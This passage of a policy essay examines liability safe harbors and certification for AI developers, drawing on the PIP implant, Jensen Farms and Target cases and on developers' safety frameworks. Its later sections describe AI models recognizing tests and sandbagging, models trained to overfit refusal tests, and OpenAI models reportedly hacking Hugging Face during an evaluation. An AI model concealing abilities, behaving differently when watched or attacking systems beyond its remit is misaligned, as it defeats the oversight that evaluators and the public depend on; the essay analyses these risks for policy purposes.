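The EU court disagreed, saying the purpose was to protect the people who use the devices. But it held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine products or read business records. If there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the body must take every step needed to find out. Whether patients can claim damages from a careless certifier depends on national law.

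#### What the auditors could have seen

The French courts therefore had to decide whether TÜV had received any warning. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, described the criminal investigation's findings. PIP's purchases of the approved gel collapsed from 2002, and in 2004 it made about 20,000 implants without buying any of that gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009, and some of them told investigators that verifying raw material supplies was one of the first steps in such an audit. The court called the mismatch between gel purchases and implant production an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

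The French courts found that TÜV's auditors had access to the purchasing accounts and did nothing about the missing gel. That finding is worse for TÜV than the account that reached the EU court, because an auditor that never opens the records can at least argue that the rules didn't require it to.

A second case, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), concerned TÜV's French subsidiary, which supplied auditors. The auditors noted large, recurring departures from PIP's approved procedures for sterilizing implants, tracking incidents and handling complaints. They played down these problems, recommended keeping the certificate and gradually grew closer to PIP.

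TÜV argues that PIP fooled it along with everyone else. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) explains that PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and concealed any sign of the unapproved one. TÜV's role was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants, and the criminal courts recognized it as a victim of the fraud. TÜV also argued in court that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' between 2002 and 2007, and that the rate rose only in late 2009. If so, injury reports would not have exposed the fraud for years.

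The defense is strong on what the rules required, since the EU court agreed that TÜV had no general duty to test implants. Its argument about concealment is much weaker, because the accounts showed the shortfall in gel purchases.

#### Who paid

PIP was bankrupt, so victims and distributors sued the certifier, TÜV. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that judgment. The Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In a separate set of cases, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability and accepted claims from 13,456 women (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents didn't establish that they had the model TÜV certified.

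In 2023 the Cour de cassation partly overturned the appeal judgments in both cases described above, because the appeal court had contradicted itself about when TÜV should have acted. It sent the dispute to a court in Lyon. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), rulings in 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable. In January 2026, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each. EFE reports that these were the first final awards, nearly 16 years after the inspectors found the gel. Earlier payments had been advances.

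Before the EU court ruled, National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that every German court to consider the question had taken the opposite view and found TÜV not liable.

TÜV's exposure to liability in France gives other notified bodies a reason to check manufacturers' invoices. A certifier under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had less reason to look closely, since it risked only losing its designation.

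### Jensen Farms

In July 2011, an auditor gave the packing facility of Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100 and a rating of "superior". Another auditor from the same firm had rated it superior a year earlier. Cantaloupes from the farm then spread the bacterium listeria. Meat+Poultry, a trade magazine, reported 146 cases in 28 states, with 30 deaths and a miscarriage.

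Jensen Farms had hired the auditing company Primus Labs, which passed the work to a subcontractor, Bio Food Safety (Gaffney, 2012, *Congress Slams Third-party Food Facility Audits*). Congressional staff who investigated the Listeria outbreak found that the auditor had graded the facility only against basic industry standards and not against the FDA's guidance on fresh produce (CIDRAP News, 2012, *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*). The FDA blamed serious design flaws at the facility and a lack of awareness of safety standards.

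SEJ's *Inspectors Ignored FDA Guidance Before Listeria Outbreak, Report Finds* says that the July audit recorded three major deficiencies. The farm still scored 96, so together they can't have lowered its score by more than four points. This kind of scoring lets a facility offset a serious fault with many easy points, and a retailer that sees only the total won't know about the fault.

A representative of one of the auditing companies told the investigators that audits are not intended to help clients improve food safety, according to the Associated Press' *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012). But retailers often rely on them to decide whether food is safe to sell. The farm seems to have trusted its auditor too. It bought a piece of used equipment partly on the auditor's advice, and the FDA later named that equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak.

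The owners may have believed their facility was safe because a professional had twice rated it superior, so this isn't a clear case of a firm producing paperwork for show. An AI developer that passes a certifier's tests could make the same mistake, especially if it assumes the certifier has more experience with a danger than it has itself.

The FDA did not regulate third-party auditors at the time. Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* described the grower, the distributor, the auditing company and its subcontractor as blaming one another. The farm's owners, Eric and Ryan Jensen, pleaded guilty in 2013 to federal charges of selling contaminated food.

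### Target

Card companies require merchants to meet a security standard before they may process card payments. Large merchants usually hire an assessor to check that they comply. In September 2013, an assessor certified that the US retailer Target met the standard. Hackers entered its network on November 12 and later stole the details of about 40 million cards, along with names, addresses and other personal data for up to 70 million people.

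The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from published reports, because Target had not yet finished its own investigation. The hackers apparently got in with a password they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which used Target's network for billing and project management. From there they appear to have reached the cash registers and installed software that copied card data as customers paid.

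Target's certificate covered only the part of the network that handled card information. The standard required two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to that part. The billing system was not technically connected to the registers, and a former manager said that Target rarely asked low-level contractors for a second factor. A certificate for one part of a network gives little protection if an intruder can reach that part from another. A certificate that covers an AI model might not cover the tools and accounts that its user connects to it.

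Some controls that the standard required may also have been missing. The committee's staff pointed to an old default account that the hackers may have exploited and to a requirement to monitor critical files for changes. If those controls were absent, either the assessor missed the gaps or they opened after the assessment. Target told investors it expected the card networks to conclude that it had not been compliant. Finding a company noncompliant after a breach protects the standard's reputation, but it leaves unclear what a certificate means before one.

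Target's security software raised urgent alerts on November 30 and December 2, when the hackers installed programs to send the stolen data out. Target's staff didn't respond, and they had not allowed the security software to delete such programs automatically. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on December 12.

The breach had cost Target $248 million by the time the Congressional Research Service published *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. The certificate gave Target no immunity, so the company had plenty of financial reason to be careful, and it had bought software good enough to catch the thieves. Its failure is therefore little evidence about compliance ceilings. But it does illustrate a weakness of any certificate that describes equipment and procedures on a particular date, because safety also depended on someone reading the alerts two months later.

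Target ignored security alerts, which would make it hard for the company to claim Ohio's safe harbor for data breaches, because that protection depends on following a security program. A rule that required only a valid certificate would have protected Target.

### A dispute over automated compliance

A recent dispute concerns the certificates that software companies show to business customers. The main ones are SOC 2, an outside auditor's report on how a company protects data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Delve, a startup valued at $300 million, sold software that it said used AI to help companies get these credentials quickly.

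*Delve*, published in March 2026 by the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026), accuses the company of that name of faking evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them, and skipping major requirements while telling clients that they fully complied. It also alleges that the auditing firms approved whatever they received. If the accusations are accurate, the arrangement resembles Gujarat's ordinary market for pollution audits.

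Delve disputes the claims and, according to Inc., attributes the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. Inc. also reports that several clients have announced that they are moving to competitors. Identical wording is weak evidence of fraud, because honest auditors reuse templates too. Checking whether the companies had the security measures described in their reports would provide stronger evidence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

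An honest client in that position would have thought it was buying security checks. Legal protection based on such a certificate would have covered the client even though nobody had examined its security, and the client would not have known that.

### Failures are a biased sample

Case reports are useful for tracing how a failure happened. At PIP, the approved gel disappeared from the purchasing records, the auditors had access to those records, and nobody made an unannounced visit. Each step suggests a remedy, such as comparing purchases with output. Cases can also disprove a claim that a certificate guarantees safety.

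These cases don't show how often certificates fail, because investigators write about certified farms whose food killed people and not about the certified farms whose food didn't. Suppose 1,000 audited farms cause one outbreak in a year, while 1,000 similar farms without audits cause four. The audits would have prevented about three outbreaks, but the one audited farm that failed would still produce a story like that of Jensen Farms. The story would be the same if the audits had prevented nothing.

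These cases also don't establish what would have happened without the certificate. Target might have had weaker security if the card companies had demanded nothing. Without an audit to ask for, retailers might have inspected the Jensens' facility themselves or bought the melons unchecked. PIP's managers were willing to commit fraud, so a stricter certifier might have caught them or might only have led them to forge better records.

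The missing gel is easier to spot in hindsight. TÜV argued that spotting it at the time would have meant picking out one product among many raw materials, then adjusting for existing stocks and canceled orders. That objection would be fair if the shortfall had been small, but it is less convincing for a year in which PIP made 20,000 implants and bought no approved gel.

### Anti-harassment policies as a legal defense

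American law on workplace harassment offers many more cases, and in them a company's procedures can earn it a defense in court. In 1998, the US Supreme Court decided *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* on the same day. An employer is generally liable when a supervisor sexually harasses an employee. But if the supervisor did not fire, demote or otherwise formally penalize the employee, the employer can defeat the claim by proving two things:

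- it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly;
- the employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure or to avoid harm in some other way.

An employer sued over a supervisor's sexual harassment can sometimes raise an affirmative defense, like the one in the March 2025 version of SB 813. The employer can start proving its half of the defense with a written policy that includes a complaint procedure, but the Supreme Court did not treat the policy alone as sufficient. It denied the defense to the city of Boca Raton, which had a policy but had never distributed it to the lifeguards at the beach where Beth Ann Faragher worked.

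*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) describes legal endogeneity, a process in which companies' own practices shape what judges think the law requires. (Lauren Edelman, a Berkeley professor of law and sociology, is not the Edelman who studied TRUSTe.) Employers adopt anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, and trial judges decide how closely to examine them. These practices come to symbolize compliance with antidiscrimination law, first among employers and then in the courts.

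Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analyzed a representative sample of federal judges' opinions in employment discrimination cases from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In some opinions, the judge inferred that an employer had not discriminated because it had anti-discrimination procedures, without seriously examining those procedures. Employers were much more likely to win those cases.

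The finding closely fits the fear of paper compliance. If a judge only checks that a policy exists, a written policy helps an employer in court as much as a program that works. Suppose writing a policy costs $10,000, while training managers and investigating every complaint costs $200,000 a year. An employer that cares only about lawsuits, and expects judges not to look further, will only write the policy.

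Several things limit how much weight the study can bear:

- A judge who already thinks an employee's case is weak may mention the employer's policy as one more reason to reject it. The policy would then appear in many employer victories without causing them.
- The sample ends around 1999, about a year after the Supreme Court created the defense. It therefore describes a habit that judges had formed earlier, and it can't reveal whether the defense made that habit stronger.
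- The two articles are not independent confirmation of each other, since Krieger and colleagues state that they come from the same data set.
- Court opinions record who won. They don't record whether harassment became less common at companies with policies, and most people who experience harassment never bring a case that ends in a written opinion.

Supporters of the policies can also point out that even a perfunctory one gives employees somewhere to complain. They can add that the defense gives employees a reason to complain early, while the employer can still stop the harassment, because it depends partly on whether they used the policy. But this only helps if complaining is safe. An employee who expects retaliation may stay silent, and the employer can then cite that silence in its defense, although a court might find the silence reasonable.

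An AI safe harbor would lack the part of the harassment defense that concerns the employee's conduct. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has no complaint procedure to ignore, so the developer would only have to prove that it met the safe harbor's conditions. Judges in the harassment cases could examine the employer's procedures, even when they didn't, but under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a valid certificate would have settled the question.

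The signed version of SB 813 leaves judges free to examine an audit, but the employment cases suggest that some judges might give a developer credit merely for having commissioned one. Under AB 1405, an audit report has to list its own failures, so a plaintiff's lawyer could read them to the court. Employees usually lack this advantage because an anti-harassment policy doesn't list its failures.

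## What AI developers' own testing shows so far

Employers and judges have spent decades working out how much a written anti-harassment policy helps an employer in court, but AI audits have no such history. California's criteria for IVOs under SB 813 aren't due until May 2027, so no developer can yet show a court an IVO's report. The evidence about AI developers is therefore indirect, and comes from what they test and publish while injured people can still sue them and statutes require fairly little.

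That evidence still bears on how far developers already go beyond a condition like the one in Illinois's SB 3444, and why. The economic models left both questions open. The further developers go, the more effort a safe harbor could lead them to cut.

### Current practice and the legal minimum

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the current legal minimum for large frontier developers in the state. A developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework and send the state's emergency services office a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

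The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's SB 315 will add yearly independent audits, but only from 2028 (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). For now, outsiders judge developers mostly by what the companies publish or choose to disclose.

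In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. In risk assessment, the category that covers the tests, the top three companies all got a C+ and no other company scored above a D+.

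*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company that tests more than it promises gets no credit for the extra testing.

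The assessments are less independent of one another than they look. Robert Trager of Oxford, who sat on the Future of Life Institute's panel, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did two of the people who wrote the Stelling study. All three groups assume that catastrophic AI risks call for formal risk management, and someone who doubted that would probably grade differently.

Developers can score low on these demanding scales and still meet SB 3444, which requires much less. The table compares the seven things the bill requires a developer to summarize with what the three assessments found.

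| Item in SB 3444's protocol | What assessors found in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests for foreseeable critical harms | OpenAI's are comparatively broad and Anthropic's tests of autonomy are solid; xAI's have large gaps |
| Risk thresholds, and actions the developer may take | Thresholds often use subjective words such as "severe", and most frameworks leave major decisions to the company's discretion |
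| Safeguards, and whether they work | Safeguards against loss of control are mostly research plans |
| Whether and how outsiders assess risk | Participation is voluntary, and most outside evaluators get only an ordinary user's access |
| Security of unreleased models | Company policies generally cover information security |
| Monitoring for harm after release | Outside assessments happen once instead of continuously |
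| When new risks call for more assessment | Companies often update systems without giving outside evaluators new access |

The leading developers could satisfy nearly every row by summarizing what they already do, so the bill's minimum is below their current practice. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no framework, so the bill would require more than they do now, though only that they write a short document and follow it.

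The gap between what developers do and what SB 3444 requires is widest for outside testing, which the bill doesn't require. OpenAI leads the Future of Life Institute's risk assessment category partly because it works with a range of outside testers. Under SB 3444, OpenAI could end those arrangements, disclose that it had done so, and still be immune.

Even the best outside testing has been modest compared with audits in other industries. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as of December 2025 developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used confidential information, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. In some promising exceptions, METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems, and government institutes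 in the US and UK tested some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* ranks possible audits on four levels of assurance. It counts METR's review among the first to reach the lowest level and describes the top two as impossible with today's methods.

A legal minimum can also cover fewer kinds of harm than companies already address. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that developers' policies partially cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm, while SB 53 doesn't cover them. Families have filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits over chatbots and suicide, according to the Future of Life Institute. SB 3444's immunity would not apply to those suits.

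Legislators could ask for much more without going beyond what some company has already promised. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Lawmakers have instead mostly copied the commitments that companies have in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found the same few measures recurring in state bills and international rules, including a published safety framework, often in redacted form, and an assessment of the model's risks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised the flexibility it leaves developers. If Frakes and Jena are right that a medical standard based on customary practice gives doctors no reason to improve, a safe harbor based on these shared commitments would likewise give developers no reason to improve.

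### Does a developer follow its own framework?

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project challenged OpenAI's compliance with the law. In February 2026, OpenAI had released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and classified it as its first model to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at that level, intended to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

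Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the company's reply. OpenAI said that the safeguards are necessary only when a high cybersecurity risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. (Encode's president sat on the Future of Life Institute's grading panel.)

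OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group.

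California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the public evidence doesn't establish who was right. But the dispute suggests how a lawsuit under SB 3444 might go. A victim could defeat the developer's immunity by showing that it broke its own protocol, and the developer could answer that the protocol was ambiguous and that it had explained the intended meaning on the day of release. A precise protocol would be easier to enforce, so a developer that wanted secure immunity would have reason to write a vague one.

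Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the violation he alleged especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, who note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The extra safety test in the opening worked example cost $2 million, so avoiding one fine wouldn't justify running it, even if the fine were certain. SB 3444 would remove a much stronger legal threat, a lawsuit over a $1 billion accident.

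### Commitments that shrink

Developers can also change what they promise. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared consecutive versions from the seven that had revised theirs under a new version label. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed meaningfully, 230 (75 percent) were weakened, removed or moved to another document.

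Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up research using benchmarks such as doubling the pace of 2020–2024. The newer text refers only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but its newer framework leaves third-party evaluation to the company's discretion.

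The largest retreat in Zhu's data is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. It explained at length why it was loosening promises to act alone, but Zhu found that it didn't identify 27 of these 86 changes. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Keeping such a list requires a company to look for dangers beyond those it already tests for, the kind of effort that a compliance ceiling would discourage.

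The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model neared a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Its panel also criticized some companies for commercial conduct that didn't match their public statements. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had reported a similar gap in the previous edition of the institute's assessment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

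Zhu's 75 percent leaves out 173 new commitments, about a third of which come from a single revision by Meta. If we include them, developers weakened, removed or moved commitments in slightly under half of all the changes. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and without those cases the 75 percent falls to 70. Language models made by Anthropic helped with the coding and performed the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two different models agreed closely with Zhu on the direction of change, so the broad finding seems sound. A weakened commitment may also be a sensible correction of an impractical one, and counting changes can't show whether it was.

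These retreats happened while companies remained open to lawsuits. Liability evidently wasn't enough to make them keep their promises, which is some evidence that developers expect to pay for only a small share of the harm they might cause. In the economic example, a demanding condition for immunity could raise effort in this situation. But SB 3444's condition is whatever the developer's protocol contains, so a developer that weakened its protocol would also weaken the condition.

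Zhu compared three framework revisions from before SB 53 took effect with five from after it. Of the commitments that companies changed, they weakened 78 percent before the law and 72 percent after. Making frameworks legally binding might be expected to speed up the retreat, since companies now face a penalty for breaking their commitments, but eight revisions are too few to establish a trend. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a justification for any material change, yet companies' own accounts failed to clearly identify 67 percent of changes after the law took effect, slightly more than the 60 percent before.

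### Doing more than the law requires

Developers sometimes restrict their models more than safety statutes require. In 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, they built systems that they judged too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. The most striking was Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. SB 53 let Anthropic decide how to handle such a model, and the company chose to restrict it. When Anthropic released a version with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days on national security grounds. Anthropic's own standard was stricter than the safety statutes but not strict enough for the department.

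Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That decision was about the model's use, not its testing, but it shows that a developer may turn down revenue for reasons other than liability.

Calls for restraint are weaker evidence. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each call applied only if several well-funded companies, in countries including the US and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None committed its company to go first or specified what would trigger or end a pause.

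After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said California's SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but stricter rules could also protect its lead by burdening competitors. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the hack. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so an incident can be a serious warning and still fall well below the threshold.

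A company that restricts a dangerous hacking tool may be responding to pressure from customers, governments and staff, but it also avoids being sued over the tool, so the two motives are hard to separate. A safe harbor would remove whatever part of that caution, if any, comes from liability, but the size of that part is unclear from the record.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53's light approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules, since frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise. The report concedes that California must still strengthen its system for evaluating models. On this view, low minimum requirements are acceptable as a first step. They would be harder to defend if meeting them also granted immunity, because developers would be protected before the state had learned which tests matter.

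### Why a list of tests ages quickly

A statute could avoid the problems of protocols that developers write themselves by specifying the tests. But tests of AI models go out of date quickly and can mislead in other ways, so a certificate issued at release may provide little information about the risk it is meant to cover.

#### Tests that run out of difficulty

The Future of Life Institute reports that AI systems increasingly saturated tests of their abilities in the first half of 2026, meaning that they scored too high for the tests to measure the limits of those abilities. Suppose that a certifier uses 50 hacking exercises, the hardest of which takes an expert a full day. A model that solves only five falls well short of an expert, but one that solves all 50 might be slightly better than the exercises require or capable of attacks that would take a team months.

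A certificate based on saturated tests can still trigger safeguards, but it can't show how strong those safeguards need to be. Exercises with known solutions also can't directly measure whether a model will find flaws that nobody knew about, as Mythos did. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the developers' own plans scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A fixed list would have the same weakness, because its drafters can include only the dangers they have already thought of.

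#### Tests that were wrong from the start

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes several problems with benchmarks, the standard question sets used to test AI models. Some questions are poor, and some models have seen the questions or answers during training, which is called contamination. Some benchmarks measure something other than the ability they are meant to measure.

Contamination will make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model has memorized the answers to a test of weapons knowledge. The riskier error occurs when a model has memorized which requests to refuse, because it will then look safer than it is.

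Negligence law can partly account for later discoveries of this kind. If testers had publicly criticized a benchmark before a developer relied on it, a victim could argue that a reasonable developer would have used a better one. Under SB 3444 or the March 2025 version of SB 813, that argument would no longer have been enough.

Standardizing the procedure doesn't fully solve this, because some of the most useful tests are not standard procedures. In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave, much as hired hackers probe a company's network. The results depend on the testers' skill, so two developers could meet the same requirement with very different amounts of scrutiny.

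#### Systems fitted to the test

A developer that knows the test can also train the model to pass it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) defines specification overfitting as a system focusing so heavily on a specified measure that it gets worse at the broader requirement behind the measure, or at its main task.

Suppose a certificate requires a model to refuse 1,000 listed dangerous requests, and the developer trains it until it refuses 990. The model may have learned to refuse only certain phrasings and still answer when someone asks in different words. It may also have become so cautious that it refuses a pharmacist's ordinary question about drug doses. The certificate would record a 99 percent success rate in either case. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as the RAV4 could end up stronger on the side that the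 insurers' institute tested without anyone at Toyota intending to harm passengers.

Roth and colleagues examined 74 papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured a property of an AI system such as fairness or robustness. Sixty-two tried to improve the measure, but only 48 studied how that affected other measures. Fifty-nine gave no recommendation on how to use the measure during development, and only one gave a concrete recommendation for improving the system overall. The papers predate today's frontier models, so they can't show how often developers overfit safety tests now, but they suggest that researchers had little settled advice to offer certifiers.

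Under the EU's AI Act, a system that meets an official technical standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement unless shown otherwise. Roth and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that every requirement has an accurate measure and that changing a system to satisfy the measure won't harm its overall performance. They also expected that, under the product liability rules then proposed, people harmed by a compliant system would find it much harder, if not impossible, to establish liability. That would give developers a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to fit their systems to the standard.

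#### Models that recognize a test

An AI model might behave differently during a test even if its developer is honest, much as some Gujarat plants may have run their filters only on audit day. Test questions are often tidier than real requests, and a simulated computer network may lack the clutter of a real one. A model that picks up on such differences might behave more cautiously during the test than afterwards, or perform a dangerous task less well than it can. Stelling and colleagues list this concealment of abilities, known as sandbagging, among the ways advanced AI could undermine risk management, though they present it as a possibility and don't measure it.

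If a model recognizes that it is being tested, a pass shows how it behaves under test conditions but leaves its behavior elsewhere uncertain. Sending a second auditor to repeat the measurements exposed false reports in Gujarat, but it would not solve this problem, because the model could recognize the second test too. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary use, or study how the model behaves with real users. The best evidence from real users arrives only after release, when a certificate based on pre-release testing already protects the developer.

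#### Products that change after the test

The developer may also change the product after testing it, by adjusting the model or the software around it, and customers find new uses for both. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The refrigerators Houde studied used as much electricity a year after certification as before, but an AI system may have new abilities by then.

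SB 3444's waiver for similar models relies on the developer to foresee such changes. A certificate that lapsed with every update would not depend on the developer's foresight, but it would force developers to seek recertification constantly. Some might also delay safety fixes, since each fix is an update.

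## Design features meant to reward testing beyond the requirement

If tests become outdated within months, a safe harbor tied to a fixed list will protect developers for running tests that reveal little. Several writers have proposed ways to keep developers and their certifiers doing more than the minimum. Ball's 2025 framework is the most detailed of these for private certification, and it includes an unusual penalty meant to prevent certifier shopping.

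### Ball's framework

Ball wants a legislature to create a commission that licenses private bodies to certify AI developers. In a federal version, the members would include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and people from outside government appointed by Congress and the president. The commission would judge whether applicants had the technical skill and were independent of the industry. It would audit each body periodically, investigate signs of negligence and revoke licenses. Ball would not let it write broad rules, because he fears political interference and mission creep.

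Each licensed private body would publish technical standards for safety and security and audit its clients once a year. Developers would choose whether to join a body and which one. Victims could not bring tort claims (civil claims for injury or loss, including negligence) against a certified developer over harm that someone else caused by misusing its model. The body could withdraw this protection from a client that broke its standards. A developer would also lose it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence (extreme carelessness).

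The protection covers only misuse. If a criminal uses a certified model to write malware and robs a bank with it, the bank can't sue the developer. Victims can still sue if the developer's own model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes also survive. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore still sue OpenAI, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during an evaluation. Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected developers against claims over both misuse and a model's own actions once the harm was large enough.

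Ball defends the limit by comparing frontier models to electricity and the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. But according to *Catastrophic Liability*, nuclear plant operators stay liable for harm that third parties cause if the plant's security was inadequate. A frontier developer seems closer to the nuclear operator in this respect, since it can read requests and refuse them, while a power company can't tell what customers do with its electricity. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that governance should encourage.

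The limit matters for testing because many of the most important tests concern misuse, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon. For these tests, a certified developer would have little legal reason to do more than its certifier asked, except to avoid gross negligence. It would still have its full legal reason to test whether a model acts on its own in harmful ways.

### The threat to revoke a certifier's license

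If the commission revoked a certifier's license, all of the certifier's clients would lose their protection. In Ball's example, Companies A and B both choose Private Regulator C because it is the most lenient. Company B's poorly supervised models cause major harm, the commission revokes the license, and Company A loses its protection too. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball calls the rule a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

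The first worked example gives a rough idea of how credible the threat of revocation would have to be. A developer saved $17 million by choosing a certifier that required level 1 instead of level 3, and the expected harm at level 1 was $60 million. If revocation made the developer liable for all of that harm, it would expect to lose money by choosing the lenient certifier only if it thought the chance of revocation was above 28 percent.

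Even that holds only if revocation also removes protection for accidents that have already happened, which Ball doesn't specify. If it removed protection only for future accidents, Company A could switch certifiers and lose very little.

A government would also find the penalty hard to use. Suppose that Regulator C certified three of the largest developers and had supervised only one of them badly. Revocation would expose the other two to lawsuits and send all three to rival certifiers that might not have the staff to take them on. The developers would lobby against it and might go to court. They could also cite Ball's argument that a single bad ruling might set the American AI industry back in its competition with China. The more large developers a certifier had, the stronger these objections would be. Developers might therefore gather under one certifier because its size protected it from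 revocation, and Ball's rule is meant to prevent that crowding.

Examples from other fields suggest that governments revoke the licenses of small certifiers more readily than those of large ones. New York revoked 66 vehicle inspection station licenses in 2010, but any driver could go to another garage. Large accounting firms are a closer comparison. US prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen in 2002 over its work for the energy company Enron, and the firm collapsed. Three years later, they settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of putting the firm on trial.

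Smaller penalties would be easier to impose. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors for serious violations and revoke credentials. A fine is a more believable threat than revocation, but it falls on the certifier alone, so Company A would have less reason to care whether its certifier was any good.

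### Protection that leaves a reason to do more

#### Thresholds and caps

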